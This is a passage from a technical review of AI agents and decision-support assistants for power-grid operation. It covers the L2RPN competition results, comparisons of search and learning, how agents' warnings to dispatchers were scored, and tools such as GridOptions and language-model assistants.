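$Q$ is the average reward the search has found after action $a$ in state $s$, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried the action, $P$ is the probability a trained network gives it, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. As an invented example with $c=1$, suppose the search has tried action X 20 times, with $Q=0.6$ and $P=0.1$, and action Y four times, with $Q=0.4$ and $P=0.5$. X scores 0.62 and Y scores 0.89, so the search tries Y next, because the network gives Y a higher probability and the search has tried it less often. If Y's $Q$ is still 0.4 after 20 tries, its score falls to 0.55 and the search returns to X.

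The 2022 winner cut its list to 2,000 actions and used a separate program for redispatch, which drew random plans, kept the best ones, and drew new plans near those. The agent preferred topology actions. When neither topology nor redispatch was enough alone, it worked out the best redispatch for each of its top five topologies.

The agents in second and third place were not trained. The runner-up simulated 314 topology actions, chose the best, and left redispatch to an optimiser. Its developers had also tried reinforcement learning but could not get better results with it. The third-placed agent, which never split substations, combined 1,000 randomly selected line-switching actions with redispatch and at each step chose the option that most reduced the highest line loading.

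### The 2023 winner by Artelys

Artelys won the Paris Region contest with a set of specialised programs run by an expert program, which it calls a multi-agent framework. While no line is close to its limit, the agent does nothing or undoes its earlier changes. When a line gets too full, a topology program proposes an action. Artelys built this program with Huawei's method (a short list, a search, imitation, then PPO), adapted to a grid where the agent can act in three areas at once. If the topology action isn't enough, a redispatch program solves a convex optimisation problem, for which an algorithm can reliably find the best solution. It minimises overloads, cost and carbon emissions, first on the current topology and then on the best ones proposed. The agent simulates the result before applying it.

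The survey by van der Sar and colleagues lists a different 2023 winner, the company La Javaness, with Artelys second, but it seems to describe another contest, a rerun of the 2022 edition with TU Delft. La Javaness also followed Huawei's method, but with three Teachers: one for ordinary overloads, one for attacks on a line, and one that looked for actions to protect the grid against a possible future attack.

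By 2023 the leading designs all used simple rules while the grid was calm, a trained network to rank a short list of topology actions, simulation to check the ranking, and an optimiser for redispatch.

### Does learning beat simple search?

Recent studies have tested some of these parts separately. Marchesini and colleagues tested standard learning algorithms on month-long scenarios with only 50 topology actions. On the 14-substation grid, PPO alone kept the grid running for 74% of the month. Adding a rule to do nothing while every line was below 95% of its limit raised this to 99%, and raised another algorithm's result from 7% to 86%. Rules also helped on the larger grids, but no agent there survived 30% of the month. On the 36-substation grid with an opponent, for example, PPO survived 6% of the month alone and 29% with a rule that also restores the original topology in calm periods. These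 agents did not simulate candidate actions before acting and trained for at most 48 hours, so the contest winners would probably do much better.

Zetto and colleagues compared several designs on the 14-substation grid over four-week scenarios. Doing nothing kept the grid running for 10.5% of the time on average, PPO with topology actions for 40.3%, and a PPO agent with the field's usual rules and refinements for 91.8%. Their tree search reached 98.4% with a simple reward of 1 for each step survived and 0 for a failure. A reward with several goals did far worse, which fits Baidu's choice in 2020.

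Zetto and colleagues also removed the trained network's guidance from the search. In this test, with their original reward, the unguided search peaked at an average of 7,220 of 8,064 steps, compared with 7,250 for the guided one, and needed fewer training steps. A version that learned to estimate the value of each action had not finished training after 72 hours. They suggest that the "intelligence" may lie more in search and physical rules than in the learned policy. That is plausible for 14 substations, where a search can cover much of the action list, but it is weak evidence about larger grids. The reported scores are also the best averages each design reached in training, so they somewhat overstate the performance of all the designs.

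In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) tested learned agents on three grid sizes. Their own agent uses a network to predict the highest line loading after each action. It keeps the actions with the lowest predictions (512 on the larger grids), and a PPO policy chooses among them. They compared it with plain PPO and a greedy search that simulates every candidate action one step ahead. On the largest grid, they replaced the greedy search with a topology-only version of the La Javaness agent. The table gives the average number of steps survived, out of 2,017 (one week).

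| Grid | Plain PPO | Greedy search | Dogoulis and Cordy's agent | La Javaness agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 1,679 | 2,017 | 2,017 | – |
| 36 substations | 1,391 | not given | 1,774 | – |
| 118 substations | 113 | – | 435 | 718 |

The greedy search completed every test week on the smallest grid, so that grid can hardly separate a good agent from a simple one any more. Researchers still use the grid, including for *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (September 2026). On a grid with 36 substations, the greedy search also earned a higher reward than the learned agent, but it took 184 milliseconds per step, while the learned agent took less than one. That difference matters in a contest or in training, but a dispatcher who has minutes to decide would not notice it.

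The 118-substation grid is still very hard to run. The La Javaness agent lasted about two and a half days on average, and Dogoulis and Cordy's agent lasted about a day and a half. Both had a handicap, since the La Javaness agent could not use redispatch and Dogoulis and Cordy's agent could make only one change per step, although the rules allow several. With only five test weeks, a couple of unlucky line failures could shift these averages a lot.

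In 2025, van der Sar and colleagues trained a network on the simulated line loadings after every action, whereas Huawei's Junior had learned to copy only the single best action. The network beat the leading reinforcement-learning agents on the 118-substation grid of 2022, which suggests that simulation can also train an agent better than trial and error does.

Learned redispatch has done badly in these tests. In Zetto and colleagues' study, PPO with redispatch survived for 20.7% of the time, half as long as PPO with topology actions. This helps explain why recent winners leave redispatch to an optimiser. For topology, the best evidence that learning adds something is still Baidu's 12-point lead in 2020. None of these comparisons includes a full topology optimiser like the Elia Group's, so they can't show whether an agent would beat the tools that transmission system operators are now testing.

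### Why the actions are hard to follow

Marot, Donnot and colleagues found that more than 70% of the interventions by the top three agents in the 2020 Robustness track were a single change at one substation. For Huawei's agent the share was more than 80%, and its longest sequence had five changes. State Grid's agent sometimes made up to 15 changes in a row, at up to seven substations. Baidu's agent was in between, with more than a fifth of its sequences two or three changes long. The organisers thought dispatchers might prefer Baidu's style, but they don't report asking any dispatchers.

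Agents are most useful in hard cases. In one December scenario, the opponent disconnected a very high-voltage line at 6:00, and its power moved onto smaller lines with little spare capacity. Consumption rose until 10:00, and new overloads kept appearing. Baidu's agent kept the grid running through those four hours with 20 actions at seven substations, some in combinations of three to five. No other agent survived the attack. The organisers called some of these sequences super-human because people find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. A later attack defeated the agent, though the organisers thought a human could probably have handled it.

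A long sequence of actions is hard to judge one at a time. In the earlier example, opening one of two overloaded parallel lines makes the overload on the other worse, and the benefit comes only when both are open. Because the rules allow only one change per step, each intermediate topology lasts five minutes. A dispatcher who saw the grid get worse after the first switch might reasonably want to reverse it.

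Where an agent acts can be puzzling too. Power divides among all available paths, so splitting a substation can relieve an overloaded line several substations away. The three agents each acted at between 16 and 20 of the 36 substations, including some that only one agent used. But Van der Sar and colleagues describe an agent that completed 96.5% of its week-long scenarios on the 14-substation grid by acting at only three substations, and a dispatcher could learn its habits fairly quickly.

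An action's effects can also take hours to appear. Suppose that at 14:00 two splits would relieve an overloaded line. Split X reduces the highest loading to 85% and split Y only to 95%, but X leads to an overload when consumption peaks at 18:00, while Y lasts all night. An agent that searches or trains for long survival may well choose Y, but a dispatcher who simulates both splits for the next few minutes will see X as better. If the agent used a tree search, the tree contains the evening overload, but a trained network that chose Y directly has no such record, because training only made Y more likely in similar situations.

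Some actions have nothing to do with the current problem. Most winning agents return the grid to its usual topology when it is calm, and the Artelys agent may do this in one area while it deals with an overload in another. A dispatcher who sees both changes at once could spend time looking for a connection between them that doesn't exist.

### Which parts a person can inspect

The rules are the easiest part of an agent to understand. Anyone can read that it does nothing below a loading of 0.95, or that it reconnects lines when it can, and work out whether a rule caused a given action. Serré and colleagues built the 2022 example agent to try such rules before its trained policy, because the rules kept the grid safe in most situations. A list of 200 or 300 topology actions is also short enough for engineers to review in advance and remove any they would never allow.

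Dispatchers can also read simulation results. For each candidate action, the agent can show the predicted loading of every line, and a dispatcher can repeat the calculation in another simulator. A later section covers the limits of that check. If the agent uses an optimiser, an engineer can read the objective and constraints and confirm that a redispatch plan meets them.

A search tree contains more information, including which action sequences the agent compared, how long the grid survived in each, and where the rejected ones failed. But one decision can involve 250 simulations, so somebody would have to pick out the few branches worth showing. A dispatcher would also need to see what each branch assumes about production and consumption in the coming hours, since a plan that keeps the grid running through the evening in simulation may depend on the wind staying strong.

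Nobody can read a policy network to see why it ranks one action above another. In Baidu's agent, the network consists of a few million numbers and determines which of the 1,000 actions get simulated. A dispatcher could compare the simulated actions but would not know if the network had ranked a better one too low to be tested. Engineers can measure how much reward is lost this way by running an exhaustive greedy search on the same scenarios. Dogoulis and Cordy did this on the 36-substation grid, where their agent's reward was 5.4% below the search's.

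## Can an agent warn the dispatcher that its own advice may fail?

A dispatcher who cannot see why an agent prefers an action could still use a warning that the action may not work. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways for an agent to give this warning. The agent can attach a confidence level to every action and leave the dispatcher to interpret it, or it can raise an alarm only when its confidence is low, as some automated cars do when they ask the driver to take over. RTE chose alarms for the 2021 competition.

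The competition organizers encouraged contestants to raise an alarm when the agent had low confidence in its actions, but they scored alarms by whether a blackout followed. This is a narrower task, because an agent that recommends a needlessly expensive action has no reason to raise an alarm as long as the grid keeps running. The alarm also identifies only one of three areas of the grid, not the doubtful action.

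About 100 people took part. The organisers tested the agents on 24 hidden weeks on the 36-substation grid. An opponent disconnected one of ten lines about once a day, for two to eight hours.

### When does an alarm count?

The organisers decided that a dispatcher should ideally hear about a blackout 35 minutes ahead, which leaves time to study the problem. An alarm counts only if it comes between 60 and 10 minutes before the blackout. They considered later alarms useless to a dispatcher and earlier ones too vague.

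An agent that completes the week gets an alarm score of 100, however many alarms it sent. One that blacks out without a valid alarm gets −200. If there was a valid alarm $m$ minutes before the blackout, the score is

$$S = 100\left[1 - \left(\frac{m-35}{25}\right)^2\right] F,$$

where $F$ is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. If several alarms count, the agent keeps the best score.

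Marot and colleagues print a different formula, in which the score falls in a straight line on either side of 35 minutes. Their results fit the squared version, which RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward* also uses. For example, they list a score of 64 for an alarm 40 minutes ahead. For an alarm that names the wrong area, the squared formula gives 64 and the straight line gives 54. In the code, an alarm at either edge of the window receives the full penalty. An alarm 10 minutes ahead therefore scores −200, while one 15 minutes ahead scores at least 24.

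### The attention budget

With no limit on alarms, an agent could send one at every step and never miss a blackout. The organisers therefore gave each agent an attention budget $\alpha$, which stands for the attention the dispatcher has available:

$$
\alpha_{t+1} =
\begin{cases}
\alpha_t - \kappa & \text{if the agent sends an alarm},\\
\min(\alpha_t + \mu,\ A) & \text{otherwise}.
\end{cases}
$$

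Each alarm uses $\kappa = 1$ of the agent's alarm budget, and the agent cannot send one when less than that remains. The budget recovers by 1.5 per day, or $\mu \approx 0.0052$ per five-minute step, up to a maximum of $A = 3$. So an agent can send at most three alarms in quick succession, and the budget takes 16 hours to recover from each.

In this invented episode, an agent with a full budget sends an alarm whenever it detects an overload, but waits at least 25 minutes between alarms.

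| Time | What happens | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | A line overloads and the agent sends an alarm | 2.00 |
| 02:25 | The overload persists and the agent sends another | 1.02 |
| 02:40 | The agent clears the overload | 1.04 |
| 08:00 | Another line overloads, the agent sends a third alarm and clears the overload five minutes later | 0.36 |
| 16:00 | The opponent disconnects a line and the agent finds no remedy | 0.86 |
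| 16:35 | Blackout | – |

At 16:00 the agent has the right warning at the ideal time but cannot send it, because its budget will not reach 1 until after 18:00. It scores −200 for the week. Without the false alarm at 08:00, it would have had a budget of 1.86 and scored 100, or 67 if it had named the wrong area. The final score averages over 24 weeks and gives alarms a weight of 30%, so the false alarm lowers it by three to four points.

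On the evening of 6 January in one of the test weeks, the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, sent its last alarm 75 minutes before its blackout, 15 minutes too early to count, and then ran out of alarm budget. The winner, xd_silly, got through the same evening with four actions. It blacked out 95 minutes before the end of the week, but it had saved enough budget to send a valid alarm 20 minutes before the blackout.

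### How many blackouts came with a useful warning?

Each of the top two agents completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. All nine alarms came 15 to 45 minutes before the blackout. A valid alarm in one more or one fewer week changes an agent's average alarm score by roughly 10 points, so the difference between five and four is weak evidence of which agent warns better.

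Of the seven blackouts without a valid alarm, six came exactly 10 minutes after the agent's last alarm. Under Grid2Op's default rules, an overloaded line also stays in service for 10 minutes after the first bad reading. In these cases, the agent was probably reacting to an overload already on the dispatcher's screen, often just after the opponent had disconnected a high-voltage line.

The agents were worse at locating the trouble. Only one of the nine valid alarms has a score consistent with full credit for identifying the area. Picking one of the three areas at random would have earned full credit about three times in nine, or more often where a cascade crossed several areas. Some agents may have lost this credit by naming more than one area, since the code then withholds it.

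Marot and colleagues do not report false alarms, but their published figures also allow a rough count. The winner sent 0.63 alarms per day and kept the grid running for about 132 days in total, so it sent about 83 alarms. It warned of five of its eight blackouts in time. The runner-up sent 0.78 per day, or about 106 in total, and warned of four blackouts in time. Even if some blackouts had two valid alarms, a dispatcher who investigated every alarm would have found a blackout within the hour only about once in 10 to 25 tries. Some of the other alarms may have marked real danger that the agent then escaped, but the scores don't distinguish these from false alarms.

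### Did the best operators also give the best warnings?

On the leaderboard they did. The five best entrants came in the same order on both counts.

| Entrant | Total | Operating score | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

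But the alarm score itself rewards survival. An agent that never sends an alarm and completes 16 weeks gets 16 × 100 − 8 × 200 = 0 points, and every further week it completes adds 12.5 to its average. Some of the agreement between the two columns is therefore built in. The comparison between the top two agents is cleaner, because both completed 16 weeks, and there the winner's alarms were worth more. (How much more is uncertain. The scores listed for individual weeks average 55 and 41, not the 52 and 31 on the leaderboard, and Marot and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

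Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They attached the same simple alarm rule to two agents, one that does nothing and one that simulates many actions and takes the best. The rule sends an alarm if a line is out of service while another is overloaded. They ran each agent on 24 month-long scenarios, and every run ended in a blackout, so there were 24 blackouts to predict for each agent. A second version of the rule also simulates the loss of each line that the opponent might attack and sends an alarm if the result is bad.

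| Alarm rule | Useful alarms, do-nothing agent | Useful alarms, simulating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Line out and another overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Same, plus simulated line losses | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

If nobody acts, an overload while a line is out of service almost always ends in a blackout, and a simple rule can predict this. An agent that acts well clears most such overloads, so the same rule uses up the alarm budget on false alarms. The remaining blackouts have more complicated causes. An alarm system therefore has to model the agent as well as the grid, and improving the agent can make its remaining failures harder to predict.

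### What did the agents use as a sign of low confidence?

The winning agent used a neural network to predict how each action would change the lines' spare capacity. It used these predictions to explore sequences of up to four actions, then simulated the best few. It sent an alarm only if none of them cleared the overload, and never within three steps of the previous alarm. This explains why it used less of the alarm budget than the runner-up. It had less than one alarm's worth left only 1.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the runner-up. Its search didn't allow for uncertainty in the next four steps, so it could fail to send an alarm when a change in the wind would ruin its plan.

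SupremaciaChina's alarm rule reacted to overloads and lines out of service, with at least five steps between alarms. SupremaciaChina also used a trained model to estimate how appropriate an alarm would be at that moment, and could send one when the estimate was above 70%. In validation, adding this model to the rule improved the alarm score by a few points. The third-placed agent, maze-rl, used tree search, and according to van der Sar and colleagues it based its alarms on the same look-ahead it used to choose actions.

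None of these designs uses the policy network's own probabilities as a measure of confidence. Those probabilities only compare the actions on the network's list. An action with a probability of 90% is rated far above the others, but all of them may still fail.

### The 2023 edition asks a different question

The 2022 edition had no warning task, judging by the score that Serré and colleagues describe. The task returned in 2023, but instead of raising alarms about an area, agents raised alerts about a line whose loss they did not expect to survive. The organisers judged an alert only if the opponent then attacked the line, based on whether the agent survived the next 12 steps, or one hour.

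Agents had much less to guess in 2023, when they had to predict only their own performance after the loss of a given line, than in 2021, when they had to predict blackouts that often depended on when and where a random opponent attacked. Dispatchers already make a similar assessment, because the N-1 rule requires them to check that the grid can withstand the loss of any one line.

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives these default points for each attack:

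| | Agent survives the hour | Blackout within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | +1 | −10 |
| Alert | −1 | +2 |

From these one can work out when an agent should send an alert. Let $p$ be the probability that an attack on the line leads to a blackout. An alert earns $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ points on average, and silence earns $(1-p) - 10p = 1 - 11p$. The alert is better when

$$3p - 1 > 1 - 11p, \quad\text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

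So an agent that maximises these points warns whenever it estimates the chance of failure at more than about 14%, and most of its alerts may well be false. If the opponent attacks several lines at once, the code averages the score over the attacked lines. A blackout after an attack on three lines, with an alert on only one of them, scores −10 + 12/3 = −6.

The competition used a separate scoring class, so its exact points may have differed. The overall scoring code by RTE (2023) also keeps the alert score from falling below −300 per week.

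| | 2021 alarm | 2023 alert |
|---|---|---|
| What it names | An area | A line |
| What it predicts | A blackout 10 to 60 minutes later | A blackout within an hour if the line fails |
| Cost of a false warning | Budget for later alarms | Points, if the opponent attacks the line |
| Limit on warnings | Attention budget | None in the reward code |

The 2023 design better measures how well an agent can identify its own limits, but it provides even less information about the dispatcher. False alerts on lines that the opponent never attacks carry no score penalty, so an agent can keep several alerts active all week. The example agent that RTE (2023) published shows one way to limit them. At each step, it simulates the loss of every attackable line and ranks the results by the number of overloads. It sends alerts for at most the worst 30%, and only where a line would reach 99% of its limit. But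 it simulates just one step ahead and leaves out whatever the agent would do next, so it will also warn of overloads that the agent could clear.

Unlike the 2021 winner, Artelys led on warnings but not on operating score. The company notes that a perfect agent would never send an alert, while a poor one should send many. Its white paper explains how the agent chooses actions but not how it decides when to send an alert. It also does not report how many alerts the agent sent or how many blackouts followed them.

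### Later work on uncertainty

An alert is a yes or no, but a dispatcher may want to know whether the risk is 15% or 80%. Such a number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 15% of the cases with a 15% estimate fail. In simulation, engineers can check an estimate directly by taking one state of the grid, removing a line, and running the agent 200 times with different wind and consumption. If 30 runs end in a blackout, the risk is about 15%, just above the threshold of one in seven.

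Some researchers have tried to forecast an agent's failures with a separate model, which needs no access to the agent's policy network. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) collected about 40,000 data points from the failures of three agents on a grid from the WCCI competitions. The failures fell into five clusters with distinct causes, some more typical of one agent than another. The researchers then trained five types of model to predict failures, and LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, did best. The simple alarm rules of 2021, by comparison, could not predict the failures of a specific agent.

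Uncertainty also comes from the data an agent receives. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents and tested them with an uncorrected estimate of consumption, an estimate corrected by a statistical filter, and the true values. The corrected estimate raised the agents' total reward and brought their performance closer to that with the true values. The correction helped more when consumption was less predictable than in training. It reduced one cause of bad advice on a simplified grid model, but it doesn't give a dispatcher an estimate of whether a particular action will work.

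Dogoulis and Cordy's agent predicts line loadings when it chooses an action. These could also be used to warn the dispatcher that the action may fail, if someone first checked how often the predictions were wrong.

### No dispatcher took part

Marot and colleagues say they investigate whether human operators can develop trust in agents, but their method involves no operators. Contestants wrote the agents, a program scored them, and the dispatcher is represented only by the variable $\alpha$. The organisers chose its constants without measuring how many alarms a person can handle per day or how long a study takes. They say later competitions may adjust the 35 minutes.

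The simulation also has nobody to take over after an alarm, so the grid blacks out just as it would have without one. The results therefore cannot show that 35 minutes is enough for a dispatcher to find a remedy that the agent's own search missed. It might be in some cases, because a dispatcher can control voltage or disconnect some customers, which the agent cannot do.

The design started from the Trust Equation, Charles Green's account of trust between people, in which trust depends on credibility, reliability and intimacy. The budget represents intimacy, roughly the quality of the relationship over time. Marot and colleagues say that a relevant warning should increase it and an irrelevant one should reduce it, but in their formula every alarm uses one unit of the budget whether it is right or wrong, and the budget recovers at the same speed after a good warning as after a string of false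 ones. The formula also ignores whatever else the dispatcher is doing, so an alarm uses as much of the budget on a quiet night as during a storm.

Marot and colleagues treat the best entrants' good scores on both counts as validation of their framework for evaluating trust, but the scores show only that contestants will work on alarms if alarms earn points. The same article concludes that the top two agents cannot yet be considered trustworthy enough, because they were imprecise about time and place and careless with the budget. In a talk the following year, *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, Marot (2022) said that alerting to the risk of failure can build trust once performance is good enough. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, including Marot, 2025) describes the alarms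 as preventing the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who supervise a reliable system stop following it and are lost when they have to step in.

The competition provides no evidence for that last claim, and alarms could plausibly make the problem worse. A dispatcher who relies too much on them may stop watching the grid when there is no alarm, but the winning agent gave no valid warning before three of its eight blackouts. A dispatcher who has seen dozens of alarms with no blackout may start to ignore them. The agent's leaderboard score would have been the same in both cases.

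## How do assistants present their advice to dispatchers?

An L2RPN agent sends its action straight to the simulator, but an assistant must show it to a dispatcher, who is busy with other work and is responsible for the result. Depending on the assistant, the dispatcher sees a task with suggested remedies, a ranked list of topology actions, a table of plans for the next day, or a written answer to a typed question. The dispatcher may have only a few minutes to study the advice during an overload, or an evening if it is for the next day.

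### RTE's proposal for a single screen

RTE's dispatchers supervise the grid on dozens of screens. They have to work out which alarms belong together, which problem is most urgent and what to do about it. In 2020, Marot and colleagues proposed an assistant that would replace these screens with a single interface, an approach they call hypervision. Software would combine the information from all the applications into tasks, and dispatchers would work through those instead of watching alarms.

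Each task describes one problem, such as an expected overload, with its priority and the time left to solve it. It also shows the likely cause, related events, the people involved, and the available actions with their expected effects. After the dispatcher decides, the task records the decision.

In the two-area example from the first section, the dispatcher would see two tasks at 7:00. The second area's task would probably come first, because its only remedy must start within a couple of minutes. A dispatcher who doubts the forecast for that area could change the order. Marot and colleagues want dispatchers to be able to create, edit and reorder tasks, partly because an automatic ranking may be biased. Dispatchers could also pause a task or share it with a colleague.

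Either the dispatcher or the assistant could start an exchange. If the wind forecast is volatile, for example, a dispatcher could ask to follow the steadier regional forecast, and the assistant would switch to a more detailed one as real time approaches. The assistant could ask the dispatcher to clarify an ambiguous request, and it would remember that a line is under maintenance until a certain hour. In tense situations it should interrupt less often, use fewer words and be easier to dismiss. When it is uncertain, it should give the probable reason, such as missing data.

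Marot and colleagues suggest starting the assistant on routine, time-consuming, low-value tasks, so that dispatchers can get used to it before they rely on it for difficult tasks. They did not build this assistant.

### Learned agents on the dispatcher's screen

The company enliteAI built a demonstration around a tree-search agent of the kind that won the 2022 L2RPN competition. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes how the assistant shows the search's best topology actions as a ranked list. The user can test any of them in a power-flow simulation and then selects one. The assistant applies it to the simulated grid and displays the new state. The agent produces its recommendations in less than a second, so the user's checking takes nearly all the time.

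InteractiveAI is a more general interface. According to IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025), the institute developed it with RTE, the rail company SNCF, the telecoms company Orange and the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation. AI4REALNET now uses it for experiments with assistants for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. A presentation by the project's coordinator, Bessa, in *AINETUS*, shows four elements on the screen:

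- a live view of the network, with zoom
- a timeline of past steps and events
- notifications about risks and events
- suggestions that the dispatcher can adopt

In 2026 the AI4REALNET partners began moving their power-grid software into AINETUS, an open-source project that uses InteractiveAI as its interface and Grid2Op as its simulator. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, this should keep the software available and maintained after AI4REALNET ends in March 2027.

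Most of the agents that Bessa lists for AINETUS use reinforcement learning, so AINETUS could show dispatchers advice from the kind of agent that competes in L2RPN. It also has functions that predict when an agent will fail and estimate uncertainty, so a dispatcher could see a warning next to a suggestion. According to LF Energy's *AINETUS*, the current work covers topology actions and redispatch in real time, with voltage control and alarm management planned for later.

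### How GridOptions finds its strategies

TenneT developed the GridOptions tool with TU Delft and Artelys, which won the 2023 L2RPN competition. The tool calculates the flows for a large set of topologies and then runs an optimiser on the results. It is not an L2RPN agent and has no trained policy, although papers about it call it AI-based.

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where new solar parks have changed the flows. Dispatchers check the next day's grid in the evening, so they can wait about an hour for a result. The tool produces strategies. A strategy specifies the topology for every time step of the day, and the tool finds them in five stages:

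1. **Screening.** The tool discards any topology that has more than three open couplers, leaves fewer than two lines on a busbar, or would let a single outage cut off part of the grid. For the rest, it calculates the flows at every time step, both with all lines in service and after each single outage. It uses the DC approximation, a simplified calculation that is fast because it is linear.
2. **Filtering.** The developers call this stage Tetris selection. The tool first picks the topology that stays within its limits for the longest stretch of the day. It then finds the time step that the fewest selected topologies cover, picks the longest-lasting topology available there, and repeats this until every time step has enough choices.
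3. **Optimisation.** The tool combines the remaining topologies into strategies for the whole day.
4. **Selection.** It keeps 20 to 30 strategies that are good in different ways.
5. **Full check.** It recalculates the flows for these strategies with the commercial simulator that TenneT uses in operations.

The third stage has to balance five objectives: low loading with all lines in service, low loading after an outage, few moments at which anything switches, few open couplers, and small differences between one topology and the next. The cost of a strategy $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_T$ can be written as

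$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, c_i(\tau_{t-1}, \tau_t),$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of objective $i$ when the grid goes from one topology to the next (or stays as it is) and $w_i$ is the weight of that objective. A shortest-path algorithm, like those that plan road routes, finds the cheapest sequence.

This example, with invented numbers and only two objectives, shows how much the weights matter. Over the three periods of a day, the highest loading is 70%, 98% and 70% of the limit with all couplers closed, and 85% in every period with one coupler open. Leaving the coupler closed all day gives loadings that add up to 2.38 and requires no switching. Opening it for the middle period lowers the total to 2.25 but takes two switching operations.

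| Weights (loading, switching) | Cost of leaving it closed | Cost of opening it at midday |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10 | 2.14 | 2.23 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 2.26 | 2.24 |

The first set of weights favours leaving the coupler closed, and the second favours opening it. Neither set is correct, so GridOptions draws many sets at random and keeps the best few strategies for each. Keeping several helps because a reasonable compromise may not come first under any set of weights. GridOptions also adds every strategy that keeps one topology all day.

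The fourth stage uses quality-diversity optimisation, which looks for the best solution of each kind. GridOptions groups the strategies by the substations they switch, which usually gives four or five groups. From each group it takes the best strategy for each objective, the best on average, and a few that change topology least often. Without this stage, a dispatcher might get 25 versions of the same plan, all unusable if one substation is unavailable. Elia Group's tool also searches with a quality-diversity method, MapElites.

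### What the dispatcher sees in GridOptions

The main view is a table that compares the strategies hour by hour. For each strategy, it shows the highest loading in normal operation, the highest loading after any single outage, the number of substations to switch, and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. One of the strategies is to leave all couplers closed, which dispatchers prefer when it works.

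In Viebahn and colleagues' example day, an outage would have overloaded the grid for many hours if the couplers had stayed closed. Another strategy, which switched two substations in the morning, removed the overloads at all but one time step. For each strategy, a dispatcher can open the detailed results for each outage and see the new switch positions, drawn as in the control system. The tool also marks equipment that dispatchers can't switch remotely.

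Leyli-abadi and colleagues connect this design with evaluative AI, Tim Miller's proposal that software should give people evidence for and against several options instead of a recommendation to accept or reject. The evidence in GridOptions is numerical. Lower loading counts for a strategy, while more switching and more open couplers count against it. The tool doesn't estimate how uncertain these numbers are. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would also like dispatchers to be able to enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's, which GridOptions does not allow.

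In the first deployment of GridOptions, TenneT gave dispatchers a fixed shortlist of strategies. The first and last stages took too long to produce a new set every day, and dispatchers would have had to understand each unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before using it. Each day the tool ran only the full check on the familiar strategies and displayed the new results. The search ran offline on past days, and TenneT planned to update the list about once a month, after evaluating new strategies with the dispatchers. A topology that suited only the next day's unusual flows would therefore not have been on the list.

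Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20% compared with taking no topology action. They also report a significant improvement over the strategies dispatchers often consider, but give no figures for it.

### Assistants that answer in words

Assistants built on language models let dispatchers ask questions in ordinary language. In most designs, the model interprets the question, gets the relevant data or runs a simulation, and writes up the result. Unlike an L2RPN agent, it has not learned to control a grid by trial and error.

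eGridGPT comes from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) in the United States. According to Global Transmission, a trade publication, it reads live measurements and the results of contingency analysis (simulated outages), then drafts recommendations in reply to the dispatcher's question. It tests these in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, and refines them before the dispatcher sees them. The dispatcher can trace the reasoning behind each suggestion and makes the decision. NREL's *Co-Simulation Meets AI* (2025), the abstract of a conference presentation, describes the model as designed to run on site in control rooms, which would keep grid data off outside networks.

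Global Transmission mentions benchmarking against the exams that NERC, the North American reliability organisation, sets for system operators, but it gives no scores. Even a high score would mostly show knowledge of rules and procedures, and a dispatcher also needs to know whether the advice suits the grid at that moment. The article says that current generative models are not yet good enough to be trusted in grid operations.

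RTE is working on a similar idea for grid studies, in which engineers simulate outages and possible remedies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes software that lets a language model operate RTE's simulation library. The software gives the model 34 tools for tasks such as loading a grid, calculating flows and testing outages. The model uses them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other programs.

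In the workflow that Picault and Goubet propose, an engineer can ask what would happen to a test grid if a particular line failed. A planning agent splits the request into steps and shows them to the engineer. Once the engineer approves them, other agents run the simulations and summarise the results. The engineer can then change the assumptions and continue. The software can also export the study as a script for someone else to check.

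A full set of outage results is too long for a language model to process efficiently, so the software filters out limits that the grid does not exceed and combines other results. The engineer can ask for the details. However, the first summary depends on the filter as well as on the simulator and the language model, so it can be misleading even when the calculation is correct.

In preliminary tests on standard test grids and realistically sized RTE grids, the agent completed a multi-step N-1 analysis. Picault and Goubet do not report a success rate. They plan to test the tools without a language model first, then the agents on whole studies, and finally the system with early users at RTE.

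Other projects also limit the language model to analysis or advice. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes X-GridAgent and GridMind, which pass calculations to conventional solvers, and GAIA, which leaves final decisions to dispatchers. EPRI (2026), a US electricity research institute, offers a tool for asking questions about alarms that anyone can test for free. VDE (2026), the German electrical engineering association, reports that the research organisation Fraunhofer presented GridCompanion, an assistant for control-room analysis that does not intervene in the grid.

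### One recommendation or several options?

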